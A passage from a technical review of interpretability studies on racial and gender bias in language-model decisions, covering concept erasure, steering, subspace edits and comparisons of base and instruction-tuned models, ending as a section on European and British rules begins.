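Patching swaps one group's signal for the other's, whereas erasure removes the difference between them. If a model's decisions favour one group, and erasure shrinks that gap but an equally large edit elsewhere in the model's internal state does not, then the gap depended on what erasure removed.

In the mortgage study, Gemma shows no gap in its average treatment of the two groups, so erasing μ could not make that treatment noticeably more equal. The test could still be informative. A gap might open, which would reveal paths with opposing effects that had cancelled out until the edit reached one and missed the other. The 22 pairs that received different decisions might start to receive the same one, which would suggest that names affect decisions on individual applications through the erased direction. Or approvals might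 rise or fall for both groups together, which would mean either that the direction carries something the model uses for every applicant, perhaps legitimately, or that the edit has damaged the model.

### Setting the signal to a neutral value

The simplest erasure sets the component of the state along the group direction to zero. But zero may be far from the value that either group normally has. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used an affine edit instead, which sets the component to the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

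h̃ = h − (u·h − b)u

b = ½ (u·h̄_B + u·h̄_W)

As before, u is a direction of length one, and h̄_B and h̄_W are the groups' average states. For a worked example, take a state of two numbers in which the first averages 10 for White-associated names and 8 for Black-associated names, and the second does not depend on the name. Then u = (1, 0) and b = 9. Let the decision margin be

M = ½ × (first number) + (second number) − 8.2

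| Edit | White-associated name | Margin | Black-associated name | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 4) | 0.8 | (8, 4) | −0.2 |
| Component set to zero | (0, 4) | −4.2 | (0, 4) | −4.2 |
| Component set to the midpoint | (9, 4) | 0.3 | (9, 4) | 0.3 |

Both edits make the two decisions equal, but setting the component to zero does so by making the model reject everyone. For the applicant with the White-associated name, it moves the first number by 10, five times the difference between the groups, so it is equivalent to steering strongly towards Black-associated names. Ahmad and colleagues place deletion in general on the same scale as steering, with the neutral point halfway between the two natural values.

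Zeroing can also fail in practice. In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks found that it left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their internal states are so large, though it worked for two other models.

Even the midpoint between two racial groups is a compromise, because an applicant halfway between them is a mathematical convenience. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, applies erasure only to attributes that can be absent, such as a symptom, which rules out gender. In the mortgage model, though, moving to the midpoint would change a typical state by only about half of μ, or 0.5 per cent of the state's length, far less than steering at α = 40.

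### A company description brings out a gap

Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. For the open-weight models, they used 111 real CVs and varied the name on each to signal different races and genders. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, was at most 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models.

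They then added a description of the employer, Meta, including its locations and text about its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to more than 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the settings, average gaps reached 12 points. Whenever realistic context produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

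The commercial models showed similar gaps after Karvonen and Marks deleted the Meta description's passage about bringing together people from varied backgrounds, so that passage doesn't seem to explain the direction of the bias on its own. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the racial gap under the Meta description, but the gap returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on a CV when the demographic signal changed, and none of its written explanations mentioned race or gender.

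Karvonen and Marks built the race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios unrelated to the CVs. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average state from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one. They then edited both directions at every token and every layer. The table gives averages over the four instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

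| Model | Racial gap, simple prompts | White candidates interviewed, Meta prompt: before → after edit | Black candidates interviewed, Meta prompt: before → after edit | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.5 points for Black candidates | 78.5% → 79.5% | 80.7% → 79.1% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.7 points for White candidates | 48.3% → 66.9% | 58.6% → 67.1% | −3.7 points |
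| Gemma-3-27B | 0.5 points for Black candidates | 81.2% → 86.5% | 85.1% → 86.9% | −1.1 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 points for Black candidates | 33.9% → 33.2% | 45.5% → 32.7% | −0.1 points |

The edit nearly closed the racial gap in every model. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining race and gender gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. These figures are averages, and the gap under a single instruction could be as large as 5.4 points, for gender in Gemma-3-12B. Some of this variation is noise, because with about 220 pairs per instruction, one extra interview for either group moves the gap by nearly half a point.

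In Mistral, the edit lowered the interview rate for Black candidates to that of White candidates, which hardly changed. In Gemma-3-12B, it raised both groups' rates well above the rate that Black candidates, the favoured group, had before. Karvonen and Marks attribute changes in the average rate mainly to the correction of bias, but that alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-12B's rate for Black candidates rose by 8.5 percentage points when the model already favoured them. The edit must have removed or disturbed something else that affects this model's decisions, and the drop in its MMLU score also suggests this. Karvonen and Marks report no comparison with the same edit applied to random directions, which would show how much of the change any edit of this size would cause.

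### From names to colleges

A direction built from names might neutralise only names. To test this, Karvonen and Marks removed names from the CVs and added a line about the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Gemma-3-12B and Mistral both favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, by an average of 7.6 points. After the edit, which still used directions from the synthetic scenarios, both models favoured the candidates from Georgetown and Emory, by 2.1 points in Gemma-3-12B and 1.0 point in Mistral.

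A college can indicate prestige and region as well as race, so the same edit working on both names and colleges is the best evidence that the direction represents something they share. It is also evidence that differences between names are not always a by-product of spelling or tokenisation. The reversal in Gemma-3-12B is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that the edit slightly overcorrects.

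### Why a null result on one prompt does not carry over

Under the simple hiring prompts, Gemma-3-12B, the mortgage study's main model, treated the two racial groups almost equally, and editing the race direction barely changed its overall interview rate (85.6 per cent before, 84.9 after). When the prompt included a description of Meta, editing the same direction removed a 10-point gap between the groups. A direction with no visible effect on one set of prompts can therefore have a large effect on another, and parity on a single mortgage form shows little about how the same model would decide if the prompt included a bank's lending policy.

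The effect of the company description is less clear. It may have made the model respond more strongly to race. It may also have brought more candidates close to the threshold, since Gemma-3-12B interviewed 86 per cent of them without the description and 53 per cent with it. The two models with the largest gaps under the Meta prompt were also the two that had become most selective. Measuring margins under both prompts would separate these explanations.

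In the mortgage study, steering Gemma-3-12B towards Black-associated names made it deny mortgages, yet in the hiring study the same model favoured Black candidates. The comparison is loose, because the two studies built their vectors differently and the mortgage study used very strong steering. Still, the results count against a fixed association in this model between Black-associated names and unfavourable decisions.

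Karvonen and Marks also looked inside models that seemed fair under simple prompts for signs that they would show bias under realistic ones. They estimated which sparse autoencoder features, about a quarter of the way through each network, most affected the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race and gender features among the most influential tended to show more bias under realistic prompts. They call this analysis exploratory because they had few models and many ways to run it. The method also could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

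### A learned subspace that transfers poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied racial bias in Gemma 2B Instruct's decisions on invented university applicants, described by their grades, activities and recommendation letters. The model admitted 62 per cent of applicants with White-associated names and 50 per cent of those with Black-associated names. The researchers scored bias from 0 to 50 by how much decisions on the same profile varied across names from four racial groups. Telling the model not to discriminate raised the score from 13.5 to 19.6.

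They then used distributed alignment search to find a race subspace in the last token's state. At layer 10, swapping two applicants' components in this subspace gave the same decision as swapping their names in 85 per cent of test cases. Replacing each applicant's component with the average over all races cut the bias score to 5.8. It also reversed the order of the groups, as the model admitted 63 per cent of Black applicants and 58 per cent of White applicants.

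Setting the subspace to zero gave a bias score of 2.6 for admissions. In a similar hiring task, it gave a perfect score of 0 because the model rejected every applicant, so the bias score means little without the acceptance rate. Deleting a random subspace of the same size made the model reject every applicant in both tasks. The subspace has 500 of the state's 2,048 dimensions, so deleting it probably removed much of the model's other information too.

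Nguyen and Tan next applied the admissions subspace to three other settings:

| New setting | Bias score, original | Bias score, after averaging | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

Only the transfer to hiring succeeded. With the bulleted list, the model rejected nearly everyone. With race stated outright, replacing the entire state with an average reduced the score to 5.1, almost as much as intervening on the race subspace did, so little of the effect was specific to that subspace. Stating race also changed which group the model favoured. It admitted 19 per cent of White applicants and 57 per cent of Black applicants. In Llama 3.2 3B, averaging reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring, and the subspace failed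 to transfer to any of the new settings.

The failure on the bulleted list can't be attributed to format alone, because the prompt also changed the university's stated acceptance rate from 1 to 20 per cent. The result still contrasts sharply with Karvonen and Marks, perhaps because the two studies chose what to erase in different ways. An average difference between groups depends only on the inputs, whereas alignment search picks directions by their effect on the output. With 500 dimensions to fill, the search can easily include directions that affect admissions under that particular prompt. The studies also differ in model size and in where they edited, so the method may not be the only reason.

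### Removing stereotypes while keeping names

Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether deleting features could reduce a model's stereotypes while keeping its ability to recognise groups. They asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a race or gender to 400 names and to 41 professions. Recognising that a name is typical of a group is legitimate, but assigning a race to "janitor" is stereotyping. They measured stereotyping as the KL divergence between the model's answers for a profession and an even split between groups.

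They ranked sparse autoencoder features in two ways, by their estimated effect on the model's answer and by how closely their activity tracked the group, and deleted the top 100 in each layer. The results below are for features found on the names:

| Features deleted | Accuracy on names | Stereotyping of professions |
|---|---|---|
| Race, ranked by effect | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race, ranked by correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +23.6% |
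| Gender, ranked by effect | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Gender, ranked by correlation | 87.3% → 87.5% | −4.4% |

Deleting the features that affect answers about race cut stereotyping by a third and barely affected the recognition of names. Deleting the features that only correlate with race increased stereotyping. A model that answered at random would also score well on the stereotyping measure, because its answers would be evenly spread, but its accuracy on names would fall sharply, which did not happen here.

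These results are relevant to the mortgage study, which ranked features by their association with race and found none that recognisably represented race. Even if it had found one, that feature might have had no effect on lending. Ranking features by their effect on the decision margin would be a better way to search.

The pattern reversed for education, which Shan and Mueller tested by asking the model what level of education each profession requires and comparing its answers with US labour statistics. Deleting the features with the largest effect moved the answers 75.5 per cent further from the statistics, because the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many professions. Deleting the features that tracked education brought the answers 30.7 per cent closer. Deleting the features that most affect an answer can therefore leave the model with a crude default, and whether that default counts as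 fairer depends on the standard of comparison. An even split is a reasonable target for race but not for education, because lawyers need more of it than janitors do.

Deleting the features with the largest effect also made the formatting of answers less regular, which raised perplexity by about 30 per cent on average, though by only 3.4 per cent for the race features found on names. Deleting such features did little to reduce bias when the prompt format required the model to write the group before the word instead of after it.

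### Traces that survive the edit

In theory, erasing everything that a linear probe can read takes only one condition. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than guessing if, and only if, all groups have the same average state. One direction of the proof is short. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average state, so if the averages are equal, the scores are equal on average as well. For two groups, perfect linear erasure therefore means reducing μ to zero. The smallest edit that does this is

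h̃ = h − [μ·Σ⁻¹(h − h̄) / μ·Σ⁻¹μ] μ

where h̄ is the average of all states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together.

Karvonen and Marks' edit does not quite meet this condition. Dividing by standard deviations turns u away from μ, so the groups' averages still differ by μ − (u·μ)u after the edit. For example, if μ is (3, 1) and the standard deviations are 3 and 1, u points along (1, 1), and the edit leaves a difference of (1, −1). A probe could probably still identify the group in the edited states. The gap in interviews still closed, so the remaining difference had little net effect on those decisions.

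Even perfect linear erasure can leave non-linear traces. Suppose some number in the state is 0 for every applicant in one group, and +1 or −1 with equal probability in the other. Both groups average 0, so linear erasure changes nothing. But a unit that responds only to the number's absolute value can separate the groups perfectly. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found traces of this kind in representations of short biographies. After earlier erasure methods were applied to remove gender, including methods designed for non-linear traces, a non-linear classifier could still distinguish men from women within each profession.

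A good way to check the erasure is to train new classifiers on the erased states, one for the sensitive attribute and one for the task, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) does. A trace of the attribute found this way may not affect the model's decisions, but a model that trains further after the edit can learn to use it. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured how much better a classifier recognised the professions of one gender than the other. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the erasure, but refitting the classifier to the erased states raised it to 0.158.

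### Information lost along with the target

An edit can also remove too much. If White applicants in a dataset have higher incomes on average, the difference between group averages will include income, and erasing it will remove information that a lender may legitimately use. Computing the difference from matched pairs prevents this because both applicants in a pair have the same income. But a single applicant's component along μ can also reflect income or credit score, so setting it to the same value for everyone can still remove that information. This may have raised Gemma-3-12B's interview rates for both groups.

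*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one remedy, SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that also preserves the covariance between the states and the task. This constraint protects only the tasks that the researcher specifies in advance.

The choice of erasure method can affect the conclusion as much as the choice of what to erase. *LEACE* compared two ways of erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error, in bits per byte of text, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with the smallest possible edit and to 3.24 with an older method. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. Both methods erased the same linear information, so much of the damage from the older one came from changes that weren't needed to erase it. A researcher who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies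 on parts of speech.

### Information that comes back

Erasing a signal at one layer doesn't stop later layers from computing it again. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) studied models made by merging other models' weights, and erased one component of their internal states at an early layer. By the end of the network, the component had returned to at least 99 per cent of its original size, in nearly the same direction. The paper concludes that later layers had recomputed it from inputs the edit hadn't changed. In the mortgage model, later attention blocks could similarly recompute the group signal from the applicant's name.

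One of Nguyen and Tan's controls may show this happening. They replaced the entire last-token state at layer 10 with an average over a batch of applicants, which should remove all information specific to the applicant, including race, from that state. No group's admission rate changed by more than 2 points, probably because later layers recovered the details from earlier tokens. But this makes the main result harder to explain, because averaging only the race subspace removes less information yet reduced bias far more. Nguyen and Tan don't explain the difference.

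Different cues can also influence a model through separate routes, so blocking one route may leave others open. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked three models to infer patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. They reversed the activity of selected neurons instead of erasing it. Reversing neurons linked to explicit racial terms eliminated each model's most common wrong answer in the cases they tested, while reversing neurons linked to languages and countries eliminated only part of the error. They suggest that other parts of the network partly compensate when the signal comes from indirect cues. However, the comparison favours the first set of neurons because the required answer was itself a racial term, so reversing them could stop a model from answering "Asian" simply by suppressing the word.

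Editing every token at every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, makes it harder for the model to recover the erased information. Each layer's edit changes the states that reach the next layer, so *LEACE* recommends calculating the edits in order, using states that earlier edits have already changed. Erasing race this broadly from the mortgage model would show whether any individual decisions depend on it, but only narrower edits could reveal paths whose effects cancel each other out.

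## Comparing models before and after instruction training

Steering, patching and erasure show what a group signal does in a finished model, but not how training changed it. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the mortgage result as suppression, meaning that instruction training left Gemma's racial associations in place but taught the model not to use them. Testing this requires taking the same measurements in the base model and the instruction-trained model.

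### What the comparison has to measure

Suppose a base model treats two groups unequally and its instruction-tuned version doesn't. Training may have shrunk the difference between the groups' internal states, or it may have turned the read-out direction away from that difference. For small differences at one layer, the change in the average gap between decision margins is the sum of two terms:

change in gap = r_base·(μ_tuned − μ_base) + (r_tuned − r_base)·μ_tuned

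The first term measures removal and the second measures suppression. In an invented example where each state has two numbers, μ_base is (2, 0) and r_base is (−0.25, 0), so the gap is −0.5. Training could close the gap by reducing μ to (0, 0), or by leaving μ alone and changing r to (0, −0.25), and the decisions would look the same in both cases.

Comparing the lengths of μ before and after training helps, but an intervention is a better test. Adding μ_base at its natural length to the same layer of the tuned model brings the gap back if training removed the difference, and has no effect if training changed the read-out.

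This test assumes that a direction means the same thing in both models. Du, Li and Cai (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that whether this holds depends on the concept. The direction for truthfulness was very similar before and after training, and interventions with it transferred well. The direction for refusing requests changed, and the base model's version had limited effect in the tuned model. Researchers would have to check whether a direction representing race behaves more like the one for truthfulness or the one for refusal.

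The mortgage study could not compare decisions because the base version of Gemma-3-12B approved every application, whatever the credit score. Its logit for "A" was always higher than its logit for "B", which Tripathy and Buckmann attribute to "A" being more common in the training text. Researchers could still compare logit margins within pairs, where a constant preference for "A" cancels out. But if the base model's margins don't rise with credit scores either, the model isn't doing the task, and the lack of a racial gap would be weak evidence about its associations.

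Prompts also complicate the comparison, because instruction-tuned models usually receive a chat format that base models were not trained on. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) addresses this with three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat format. The first two differ only in the model's weights, and the last two only in the prompt.

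Researchers also need to choose the base model carefully. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the weights of several versions of an OLMo 2 model. The instruction-tuned weights closely resembled a checkpoint from the end of a late pretraining stage, but barely resembled the main version released as the base model. Anyone comparing the instruction-tuned model with that released version would have attributed other differences to instruction training.

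### Stronger group effects in hiring

The largest before-and-after comparison found the opposite of suppression. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations. They generated CVs from American labour-market data and added a block stating each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications, answering "1" or "2". Wang and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic affected the choice:

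log odds of choosing i over j = Σ β × (difference between i and j in each characteristic)

Ten of the instruction-tuned models had a matching base model. Across these pairs, training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396 per cent, the advantage of Black candidates by 413 per cent and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 per cent. The coefficients show what those percentages mean:

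| Characteristic | Base models | Tuned models | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 times |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 times |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 times |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 times |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 times |
| General skills, one standard deviation higher | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 times |
| Grade average, one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 times |
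| Relevant technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 times |

Instruction training made the models respond much more strongly to everything on the CV. The base models chose almost at random, which pushes every coefficient towards zero. Measured in years of work experience, the advantage of being Black rose from 0.20 in the base models to 0.24 in the tuned models, and the advantage of being a woman rose from 0.27 to 0.32. Both increases are within the uncertainty of the base estimates. The disability penalty fell from 0.37 years to 0.22.

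With instruction training, the odds of choosing a Black candidate over an otherwise identical White one rose from about 2 per cent above even to about 10 per cent above even. This is a real increase for applicants, but it is weaker evidence that training changed how the models use group information in particular, because much of it would follow from any training that taught them to read a CV carefully. Still, if the models had learned to disregard race, they should have become less sensitive to it relative to work experience, and they did not.

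The effects also depended on what else the CV contained. CVs for candidates with no work experience omitted both the work experience section and the evidence of general skills. In the tuned models, these omissions roughly halved the advantage of female candidates, from 0.149 to 0.080, and nearly doubled the disability penalty, from 0.089 to 0.173. The base models showed no clear change of this kind. An audit using only complete CVs would underestimate the penalty for disabled people applying for their first job.

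*Monocultural Biases* (2026) also compares hiring decisions before and after training, and finds much smaller shifts in the same direction for race and gender. The coefficient rose by 0.015 for Black candidates and by 0.011 for women, and fell by 0.036 for candidates over 40. Of the ten base models, five significantly favoured Black candidates and three significantly disfavoured them. The base version of Gemma 3, the family the mortgage model belongs to, disadvantaged them most, with a coefficient of −0.07. This is weak evidence that Gemma had a racial gap for training to suppress, although that base model responded only weakly to qualifications.

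### Following the effect through the layers

Wang and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. They began with two candidates who were both male, White and not disabled, then changed one label on the first candidate, for example from White to Black. At each layer, they took the change in the last token's state and measured how far it pointed towards answering "1" instead of "2":

CE(ℓ) = (w₁ − w₂)·[h′(ℓ) − h(ℓ)]

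Here h′ is the state after the change of label, and w₁ and w₂ are the final matrix's rows for "1" and "2". CE, the contrastive decision effect, is averaged over 1,770 pairs of candidates. A positive value means the label favours the candidate.

In Olmo-3-32B, the difference between the two models' values (tuned minus base) was close to zero in the early layers for all three attributes. By the last layer it had reached +0.440 for race and +0.267 for gender, but −0.083 for disability. Averaged over all layers, even the disability difference was slightly positive, at +0.049, so training shifted disability towards rejection only in the deeper layers.

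The measure is a projection, which researchers calculate without changing anything in the model. At the last layer, it nearly restates the model's output, so its agreement with the hiring decisions there is expected. At earlier layers it still uses the final read-out direction, so a label could strongly affect the decision through a middle layer and still score zero there. The measure would also miss racial information that lies off this direction, as the mortgage study's late difference does.

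The scale of CE has the same problem as that of the hiring coefficients. If training makes a model more decisive, CE should increase for any fact that affects the choice. Calculating CE for an extra year of work experience before and after training would show whether the CE for race increased more.

To explain why disability fared worse, Wang and colleagues examined the 110,295 safety examples in Olmo-3's instruction data. Disability appeared in 4.6 per cent of them, gender in 5.8 per cent and race in 5.1 per cent. Among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, disability appeared 34 per cent less often than gender and 40 per cent less often than race. If training on such examples teaches a model to favour a group, that would explain the pattern. But the comparison covers only three groups and one family of models, so many other differences would also fit. Training the base model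 again with more examples about disability would test the explanation.

### Less expressed bias, much of it still encoded

The best support for suppression comes from a study of gender stereotypes. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, gave three models openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and recorded whether the continuation described a woman, a man or neither. An occupation's score is

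bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

and a measure called polarisation records how widely the scores of different occupations spread around their average. The models had already received instruction training. Bouchouchi and colleagues trained them further on more than 12,000 examples chosen to reduce gender bias, so their comparison concerns targeted debiasing and not the whole step from base to instruction-tuned model.

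In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instruction training moved the score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17 but changed the internal associations much less. Bouchouchi and colleagues measured how far the model's internal states for each occupation lay along a gender direction. The spread between occupations shrank after training but stayed larger than the spread along random directions. The internal ranking of occupations still matched the stereotypes that the model had expressed before training.

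They then asked the debiased model to describe people as someone in the 1950s would have. Polarisation returned to 0.39, close to its original 0.44. Erasing the gender direction at every layer reduced polarisation to 0.11 under this instruction, and to 0.08 in the model before debiasing. The direction therefore affects what the model writes both before debiasing and when a prompt brings the stereotypes back. To show how specific this effect is, they would also need to erase other directions.

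Stereotyped output from a model told to imitate the 1950s is weak evidence of hidden bias, because even a model with no stereotypes of its own would need to know what people believed then to follow the instruction. The result with bedtime stories is more worrying because those prompts did not ask for stereotypes. Debiasing training reduced polarisation in short texts for language learners from 0.28 to 0.08, but did not reduce it in stories.

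Other comparisons give mixed support for suppression. According to *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, instruction training generally raised the models' internal scores for a user's expertise but mostly kept demographic groups in the same order, as expected if training suppresses associations. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared gender stereotypes in the embeddings and outputs of BERT, the base LLaMA-2-7b and its chat version. The embeddings and outputs matched most closely in the chat version, with a correlation of 0.55. If training had hidden the associations, the match should have been weaker there.

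### A filter that precedes instruction training

When a signal fades before the output, instruction training may appear to be the cause even if it isn't. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, gave four models images of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked what the person was doing, most of the models did not mention gender. When required to guess the person's gender, they usually answered "male", even for occupations in which most workers are women. All four identified hairdressers as male in at least 88 per cent of images.

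Marin-Llobet and colleagues read the internal states by comparing the state for each patch of the image with the model's representations of gendered words, such as "mother" and "father", and counting how many of the 20 closest words were female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the female association grew until the middle of the network and then collapsed towards the end. Male associations persisted to the last layer.

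They repeated the measurement on the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B and found the same collapse in a milder form. Pretraining had created the pattern and instruction training had strengthened it. Someone who studied only the tuned model could easily have attributed the whole pattern to instruction training, as Tripathy and Buckmann do with the late layers of Gemma.

The middle-layer association affects answers in the tuned model. Erasing a gender direction at layer 16 reduced "female" guesses for nurses from 13 to 6 of 20 images (65 to 30 per cent). Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised "female" guesses for three other occupations from about 22 to 100 per cent, while adding a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. Marin-Llobet and colleagues did not repeat these interventions in the base model, so they can't show whether training changed how the association affects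 answers.

It is also uncertain whether the late collapse causes the male answers. The measurements come from the image patches, but the model computes its answer at the last token of the text. *Line of Sight* found that another vision-language model stopped relying on its image tokens well before the final layers. If the same is true here, the female signal could vanish from the patches after the model has already used or ignored it. Whatever their cause, the male answers are not fair, because losing the female signal leaves the model with a male default.

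### When training weakens the reading of race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Aligned but Blind* that training can increase bias by making a model less likely to represent race. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B with explicit and implicit prompts. In the explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed that "black" was related to, for example, a grenade and "white" to a portable cassette player. In the implicit prompts, they asked it to assign "black" and "white" to the two objects.

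| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: assigns "black" to the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The base model's score of 49.6 per cent may not reflect prejudice, since a model that agreed or disagreed at random would score about the same. The rise in implicit associations is harder to explain by confusion in the base model.

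Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the states for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour, and measured the shift towards "color" minus the shift towards "race". The score was close to neutral in the base model (−0.022) and favoured colour in the tuned model (0.188). They argue that a model that doesn't recognise race wouldn't be expected to apply what it learned about avoiding racial bias.

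Interventions in the tuned 8B model fit this account. Replacing its internal states for "black" and "white" with states from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced implicit bias from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent, mostly through the early layers. Training the model on 431 examples to read the words as racial reduced bias to 42.4 per cent. But if the model reads "black" as a colour, its answers may reflect the ordinary use of dark colours for unpleasant things. Telling the 70B model to treat the words purely as colours produced 93.6 per cent bias, almost the same as the original prompt. Sun and colleagues count an association as bias if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is defensible for harm, but it makes the result weaker evidence about the model's view of Black people.

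The result most relevant to the mortgage study comes from prompts that used names such as DeShawn and Jake, where the score was −0.038 in the base model and −0.345 in the tuned one. Instruction training made the model much more likely to treat names as signs of race. If Gemma changed in the same way, instruction training may account for part of the strength of its racial difference vector, and it would be wrong to describe the vector as left over from pretraining.

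### What the designs can and can't reconcile

These studies use the word "bias" for different relationships, and they compare different stages of training:

| Study | Training compared | How the prompt signals the group | Task | Interventions on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathy and Buckmann | None (tuned only) | Race, through names | Approve or deny a loan | Tuned model |
| Wang and colleagues | Base to tuned | Gender, race and disability, stated | Choose between two candidates | None |
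| Bouchouchi and colleagues | Tuned to further debiased | Gender, implied by occupation | Continue a text | Before debiasing; afterwards with the 1950s instruction |
| Marin-Llobet and colleagues | Base to tuned | Gender, implied by an image | Guess a person's gender | Tuned model |
| Sun and colleagues | Base to tuned | Race, through ambiguous words or names | Match words | Tuned model |

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different tasks. Bouchouchi and colleagues studied whether a model associates a gender with an occupation, while Wang and colleagues studied whether a stated gender changes a hiring decision. Training could teach a model both to stop calling every nurse "she" and to prefer female candidates. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) finds a similar combination within one task. Later training made models describe people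 as female more often in all occupations, but the base model's stereotyped differences between occupations persisted. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) extends the comparison by testing the same identity groups on seven kinds of task within each model.

The effect of training also depends on how clearly a prompt signals the group. Training made Sun and colleagues' model less likely to interpret an ambiguous word as racial and more likely to associate a name with a race. With names, the tuned 70B model gave the stereotyped answer in 38.5 per cent of cases, below the 50 per cent expected from random assignment. Unless refusals account for the shortfall, the model was favouring the Black-associated names. That agrees with Wang and colleagues' hiring results and with Karvonen and Marks, who found gaps in favour of Black candidates when they added a company description.

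It also creates a problem for the explanation in *Aligned but Blind*. If recognising race made a model apply a rule of equal treatment, stating race should have produced equal treatment in hiring, but it produced an advantage. Training may teach models to avoid treating certain groups unfavourably rather than to ignore group membership. The disability penalty suggests that this training does not protect every group.

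The equal mortgage decisions may be compatible with Wang and colleagues' hiring results, in which tuned models favoured Black candidates by about 0.10 in log odds, the same unit as the decision margin. The mortgage study could have missed an average shift of that size because its logits were rounded and its regression was imprecise. However, the hiring coefficient probably understates the shift in individual margins, because it pools models and candidates that differ in ways the regression doesn't capture, so this comparison can't settle whether the results conflict.

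The conflict over suppression remains unresolved. None of these studies adds or erases the same group direction, at natural strength and on the same task, in both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so nobody has measured how much of any change came from the representation and how much from how the model uses it. Gemma is a good place to start because both versions are public. A test could use a mortgage form that gives the applicant's name in one condition and states their race in another, with the answer letters swapped in half the prompts. This would show whether the base model has a racial gap that training could hide.

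## What a fairness audit can conclude from these tests

Lenders and regulators have to judge models before researchers agree on why the models' decisions are equal across groups. The usual fairness audit gives a model matched applications and compares the approval rates. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that this is not enough, because Gemma would pass even though its internal states contain a group difference that can change its decisions.

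They propose two additions. One is dual-layer testing, which supplements the output test with tests of internal states. Regulators could require vendors to build group difference vectors for attributes such as race, gender and age, add them at the layers that matter most for the decision, and show that outcomes do not change systematically. The other is a robustness requirement: a model's decisions should stay fair when someone rewords its instructions, retrains it or modifies its architecture. (The proposal is the researchers' own, not Bank of England policy.)

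The main argument for internal tests is that an output test covers only the prompts the auditor tried. A lender may later rewrite the model's instructions or add a policy document. If the model still associates race with creditworthiness, that change could cause the association to affect its decisions, and an internal test might give the auditor some warning.

Changing the name in the audited prompts already measures its full effect on those decisions, so an internal test can't find further discrimination there. The internal test's value to an auditor depends mostly on whether it predicts gaps on other prompts, and there is little evidence that it does. Tripathy and Buckmann leave it to future research whether models with stronger latent bias are also easier to manipulate. In one discouraging comparison, steering Gemma-3-12B suggested a bias against Black-associated names, but the realistic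 hiring prompts of Karvonen and Marks produced the opposite bias. A better test would measure how sensitive a few dozen models are to steering on a simple form, then check whether that sensitivity predicts their gaps on realistic prompts for the same task.

### What European and British rules ask for

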